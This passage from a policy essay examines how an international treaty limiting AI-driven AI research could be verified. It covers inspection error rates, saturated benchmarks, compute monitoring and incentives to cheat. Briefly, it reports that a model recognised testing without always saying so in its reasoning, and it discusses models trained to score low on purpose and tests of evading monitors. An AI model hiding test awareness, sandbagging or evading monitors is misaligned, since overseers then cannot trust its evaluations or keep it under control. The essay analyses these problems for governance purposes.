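AI also differs from most weapons, which mainly endanger the rivals of the country that builds them. If the ban's supporters are right, a country that loses control of an AI system endangers itself as well. A government that believed this would want to stop even if its rival didn't, but so far few governments seem to believe it strongly enough to act alone.

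### A halt as the purpose

If dangerous AI research ability can't be separated from useful coding and reasoning ability, a state has to limit both to be safe. This supports MIRI's treaty, which is meant to halt frontier AI development.

MIRI would let people keep using current models, so a country would lose only what it would have gained from further AI progress. Whether a freeze is worth that loss depends mostly on how much it reduces the risk of catastrophe. Suppose a freeze costs a country $1 trillion, and the country values avoiding a catastrophe at $100 trillion. The freeze is worthwhile if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by more than one percentage point. Two people who estimate the reduction at ten points and a tenth of a point will disagree about the treaty, even if they agree on how far AI research ability can be separated from general coding and reasoning ability.

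Even if current applications were preserved, countries without a frontier model could never legally train one, because MIRI's limit on training is well below the computing power used for today's best models. American and Chinese companies could keep the frontier models they have. The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty has a similar inequality between countries with and without nuclear weapons, and most of the world joined it anyway, partly in return for help with peaceful nuclear technology. MIRI's treaty would probably need a comparable offer, such as guaranteed access to existing models.

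### The incentive to defect

Even after ratifying, a country might be tempted to cheat. Suppose cheating is worth *G* if nobody notices, and being caught costs *P*. If *d* is the probability of being caught before gaining anything, cheating doesn't pay on average as long as:

*d* > *G* / (*G* + *P*)

If a violator would gain $20 billion by escaping detection and pay a $50 billion penalty if caught, inspectors need to catch 29% of attempts to remove the expected profit. If the banned technology is also the most profitable one, and the gain rises to $200 billion, they need to catch 80%. A treaty against nerve gas doesn't have this problem because nerve gas has almost no commercial value.

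However, a company can't easily earn most of that commercial gain in secret. By the end of September 2026, Anthropic had 11,900 customers that had each brought in more than $100,000 over the past year. A company that sold a forbidden model to that many customers would soon be caught. A hidden model is still valuable for espionage, weapons design or building a better model, but those gains don't depend on market size. Commercial value is more likely to make a country refuse the treaty or leave it openly than to make it cheat in secret. The remaining countries would find a rival's exit hard to ignore, because they would then be losing sales as well as security.

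### Limiting activities and keeping the models

If states limited automated AI research but left the models legal, customers would lose very little at first. Vaynman and Volpe similarly recommend managing behavior instead of limiting capabilities for technologies in the dead zone. Brakel's demand and the pacing proposals also follow this approach, which fits best with what governments have already signed.

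Developers would give up more than their customers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's core business plan as "closing the loop", or achieving recursive self-improvement, and says that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't succeed. On this reading, an activity cap would forbid what Anthropic most wants to do. But Mowshowitz also finds that Anthropic would accept pacing if the whole industry did, and a company worried about falling behind has less reason to oppose a rule that also limits its rivals.

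A company would have more reason to cheat on this ban than on a capability cap, which would prevent it from selling the improved model. If it secretly automates its research, it can sell the resulting model openly because the model itself is legal. It can credit the improvement to its staff or to more chips, and that would be hard to disprove. Even with Anthropic's cooperation, METR could only guess how much of the company's acceleration came from AI.

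A ban that depends on the purpose of the research can fail badly. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 permits work on dangerous microbes for peaceful purposes, forbids it for weapons, and has no system of verification. The Soviet Union ratified it in 1975 and ran an enormous secret weapons program for years afterwards.

Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that states that regulate behavior can respond only after the damage is done, and they consider this a tolerable risk for many new technologies. The risk is less tolerable for AI research, because the cheater may already have the more capable model by the time anyone discovers the violation. An activity cap is the easiest of these bans to ratify, but it would be worthwhile only with unusually good inspection inside the companies.

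## What inspectors would have to tell apart

Under a capability cap, an inspector receives a general model and has to decide whether it can do AI research. The inspector could mistakenly ban a harmless coding model, which would take a useful product away from its customers, or clear a research-capable model, which would then go on sale with official approval. When Anthropic's filter on AI development wrongly flags a request, the user gets one answer from a weaker model, but a mistaken ban would remove the whole model.

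### The two errors

Suppose the inspector gives every model a research test and bans those that score above a cutoff. Harmless coding models average 50 points, with a standard deviation of 10. Research-capable models might average 80 if research ability were easy to separate from coding ability, but only 60 if the two were hard to separate, because good coding models would then do nearly as well at research. The table assumes that scores in each group follow a bell curve.

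| Research-capable models wrongly cleared | Harmless models banned, if averages are 30 points apart | Harmless models banned, if averages are 10 points apart |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.5% | 44% |
| 5% | 9% | 74% |
| 1% | 25% | 91% |

With any imperfect test, lowering the score at which models are banned stops more dangerous models but also more harmless ones. Entanglement between research ability and general ability makes this worse, because the two groups' scores are closer together. Cutting the share of dangerous models wrongly cleared from 20% to 5% bans about another 7% of harmless models when the groups' scores are far apart, and another 30% when they are close.

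A more precise test would help. If it cut the standard deviation to 5 points in the entangled case, an inspector who wrongly cleared 5% of research-capable models would ban 36% of harmless ones, down from 74%. But some of the spread is real variation between models, which no test can remove, and existing tests are far from precise. On TasteVal, GPT-6 Astra's interval ran from 0.77 to 3.02 times the efficiency of the best human experts, so an inspector enforcing a cap at the experts' level couldn't have told whether the model exceeded it.

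The threshold for banning a model depends on how much more harm comes from clearing a research-capable model than from banning a harmless one. If the harm is 20 times as great, the inspector should ban any model with more than a 1 in 21 chance (about 5%) of being research-capable. People who expect a catastrophe would choose a much higher ratio. A cautious inspector therefore needs strong evidence that a model can't do research before clearing it, and by 2026 the available tests had mostly stopped providing that evidence for frontier models.

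### Tests that no longer rule anything out

Anthropic designed its automated research tasks to rule out dangerous ability. If a model failed them, the company could be confident that the model lacked skills needed to speed up research much. Passing was much weaker evidence that a model had those skills, because real projects are longer and messier. Mythos 5 passed nearly all of the tasks, so Anthropic could no longer use them to show that the model fell short of the company's threshold.

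METR tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its most difficult software problems, some of them centered on research, hoping to quickly find the upper limit of the model's ability. It didn't find one, and said it would need to develop more hard tasks to set a limit by testing alone. METR still judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier projects lasting several weeks, based on past trends and a small amount of information from Anthropic as well as the test results.

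METR's best-known measure has the same problem. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that testers estimate how long each task takes a human expert, fit a curve to the model's successes and failures, and read off the task length at which the model should succeed half the time. The method needs plenty of tasks that are too long for the model, because without them there is almost nothing to fix the upper end of the curve. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), a METR staff member's personal view, gives an estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval reaching up to 60 hours. An inspector enforcing a 40-hour cap couldn't have determined whether that model exceeded it. METR had already enlarged its set of tasks once, and its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the enlarged set as nearly saturated. Since May, METR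 has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

Longer tasks are expensive. The same METR staff member calculated that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost over $1 million. A treaty organization backed by the United States and China could afford that, but it would have more trouble building the tasks quickly enough. If the length of task that models can handle keeps doubling every seven months, a set of tasks twice as long stays useful for only about seven more months, and some of that time is spent building it. The staff member expected that by mid-2027, at the current rate of progress, no benchmark from 2026 or earlier could rule out dangerous abilities in a frontier model. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported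 that abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

All these tests are valid only if the model tries to do well. During testing, Mythos 5 showed signs of recognizing that it was being tested, and it didn't always mention this in its written reasoning. Anthropic's monitoring found no case of the model deliberately doing badly. But under a ban, a developer would benefit from a low score and could train a model to produce one.

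A model can also score low on an honest test if the testers don't put in enough work. On some tests of evading monitors, Mythos 5 did worse than the older Mythos Preview until Anthropic optimized its prompts or fine-tuned it on successful attempts, which brought it close to the older model's ordinary score. A foreign inspector would need permission to do the same, and much more access to the model than a customer gets.

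### Evidence that only the developer has

Because tests did not establish an upper limit on Mythos 5's abilities, Anthropic relied mainly on its staff's experience of using the model and on internal measures of the company's research pace. It kept most of those measures private for competitive reasons.

Company evidence of this kind can be weak even when the conclusion is right. Anthropic asked 16 of its researchers whether Opus 4.6 could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher, and they said no. METR (2026) reviewed the risk report that used this survey and objected to the small sample, the framing and the coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the report's conclusion if it had seen only the published evidence. It agreed with the conclusion because its own tests had since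 shown the model's limits and nobody had publicly reported that the model could automate a key field.

Under a ban, such a survey would be even less reliable, because researchers would have a reason to answer "no" if a "yes" meant their employer would lose its main product.

Better access helps inspectors, but it doesn't guarantee a clear answer. After METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's acceleration, its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the company's models of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In a securities filing around the same time, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, while Cotra concluded from METR's report that the company had already met it. According to METR, much of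 the evidence that Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine it.

Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, even though it was invited and had no stake in a competitor. A Chinese inspector in San Francisco, or an American one in Hangzhou, would normally get much less access. The evidence that would best show whether a model can do frontier research includes training code, records of experiments and results from unreleased models, and a rival could use all of it to catch up. Anthropic redacted METR's report for that reason, and states have refused arms inspections on similar grounds.

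### What changes after a model passes

Even a correct verdict on a model can become outdated, because people keep finding ways to get more capability out of a finished model. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) group these methods into three categories in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*.

**More computing time** can improve a model's results by letting it reason for longer or make many attempts and combine them. With one such technique, a Qwen model with only four billion weights matched larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

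Developers can give a model better tools by connecting it to other software or organizing several copies into a team. Google's Big Sleep, which gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, was the first such agent to find a previously unknown security flaw. Once someone publishes a good setup, it can spread freely.

A government or company can give a model data or equipment that its original testers never had. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialized data improved performance as much as a 1,000-fold increase in training compute. For AI research, the obvious example of such data is a company's private record of experiments.

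An inspector can certify only that a model fell short when tested with particular tools, data and spending. Goemans and colleagues suggest asking what someone with given resources could get out of the model in a given time. That approach works for a lone criminal with a small budget, but a state or a frontier company has so many resources that inspectors would have to assume it could get nearly as much out of the model as anyone could.

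Inspectors could add a safety margin to allow for later gains, but they would then ban more harmless models. In the earlier example, suppose the inspector starts with a line that wrongly clears 5% of research-capable models, then lowers it by five points. The share of harmless models banned rises from 9% to 20% if the groups are far apart, and from 74% to 87% if they are close.

One objection is that the underlying model still limits what tools and computing time can achieve. Goemans and colleagues accept that many of the most impressive demonstrations used models at or near the frontier. So adding a tool such as a debugger probably won't turn a weak model into a leading researcher. This is less reassuring for models just below the cap, which inspectors would find hardest to judge.

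### A fixed cap and falling costs

Prices also move a model's position, even if nobody invents a new tool. Epoch AI, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. If that held for research tasks, one that costs $1,000 to run today would cost:

cost after *t* years = $1,000 / 13^*t*

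That is about $77 after one year and $6 after two. A cap set at the ability to do this task might at first cover a few expensive frontier models. Two years later it would cover cheap models that thousands of businesses use for ordinary work, possibly including some whose weights anyone can download. Inspectors would have many more models to check, and each mistaken ban would affect more people. If governments raised the cap each year to spare the common models, they would permit more research ability each year.

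The estimate is for benchmark scores, though, and research also requires experiments. Suppose $100 of the $1,000 pays for chips to run the experiments, and that part doesn't get cheaper. The total falls to $169 after a year and $105 after two, when chips account for 95% of the cost. In that case, anyone trying to control research would do better to watch the chips than the model.

### What inspectors could still see

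Training compute is the easiest thing to observe, because frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialized chips. Scher and colleagues propose that governments trace existing chips through sales records, power use and intelligence work, and give inspectors continuing physical access to them. Under their draft, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. At 40% of top speed, that many chips would take about five years to reach the draft's limit of 10^24 operations, but less than three weeks to pass 10^22, the threshold above which training runs need approval. Counting chips therefore wouldn't be enough to enforce that threshold.

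A rule based on training compute doesn't account for better training methods. If these keep cutting the computing power needed for a given ability threefold a year, then in three years the 16 hidden chips could do in about ten weeks what would take them five years today. Progress can also come suddenly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind current language models, brought a 7.2-fold gain at once, equal to nearly two years of progress at that rate. The rule also doesn't cover models that already exist.

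Large experiment workloads are closer to what a research-only ban is meant to stop. A company automating its research would run many training experiments, and monitoring its data centers could show how many chips were doing this instead of serving customers. Inspectors might then enforce a limit on computing power for improving models, like the one Westover and Sheffield propose. But reinforcement learning looks similar to serving customers, because the model spends much of its time generating answers. Goemans and colleagues doubt that cloud providers will always notice unusual patterns of computing, and reading the content of the work raises legal and commercial problems. Inspectors would also miss small experiments, like TasteVal's on a single chip.

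The third option is to make companies declare how they use their models and chips, then check the declarations. Scher and colleagues propose interviewing researchers, protecting whistleblowers and gathering intelligence. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier AI research, few enough to keep in touch with. But as AI takes over more of the work, a secret project needs fewer people, so fewer might report it. Inspectors also learn little about purpose from a declaration, since a company can truthfully declare material as product development and later train a general model on it.

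### The case for a cruder rule

Under a cap on all frontier training, inspectors would only have to estimate how many operations a training run used, and a fairly rough estimate would be enough. An estimate that was off by a factor of two would still show that a run the size of GPT-4's, at about 20 times the draft's limit, was illegal. Inspectors wouldn't have to sort models by ability, so they wouldn't need to run research tests, trust a staff survey or read a rival's experiment records. Later gains from tools would also matter less, since the verdict would depend on how the model was trained rather than on what it could do.

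This rule makes the first error by design, because it bans every harmless model above the limit along with the dangerous ones. In the entangled example, a test strict enough to miss only 1% of research-capable models would also ban 91% of harmless ones. An inspector that cautious would lose little more by banning every model above the limit, and the rule would be much easier to check. An inspector willing to miss 20% would lose far more from the crude rule, since a test would spare over half of the harmless models. If research ability turned out to be easy to separate, the crude rule would needlessly ban a large number of harmless models.

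Even the crude rule requires some sorting. To enforce the research restrictions in the draft by Scher and colleagues, officials would have to decide which projects advance frontier AI and which serve other purposes, such as self-driving cars. For permitted medium-sized training runs, inspectors would check that developers used only approved methods. They would see a good deal of confidential work, and Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their plan.

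The crude rule is also easiest to enforce before research-capable models exist. Scher and colleagues warn that once an AI can substantially automate AI development, governments will have to control how people run it as well as how they train it, which requires more invasive inspection. The share of Anthropic's research that Claude already leads suggests that this point may be close. After that, data center inspectors would have to determine whether a model in use was improving other models or doing ordinary work such as accounting.
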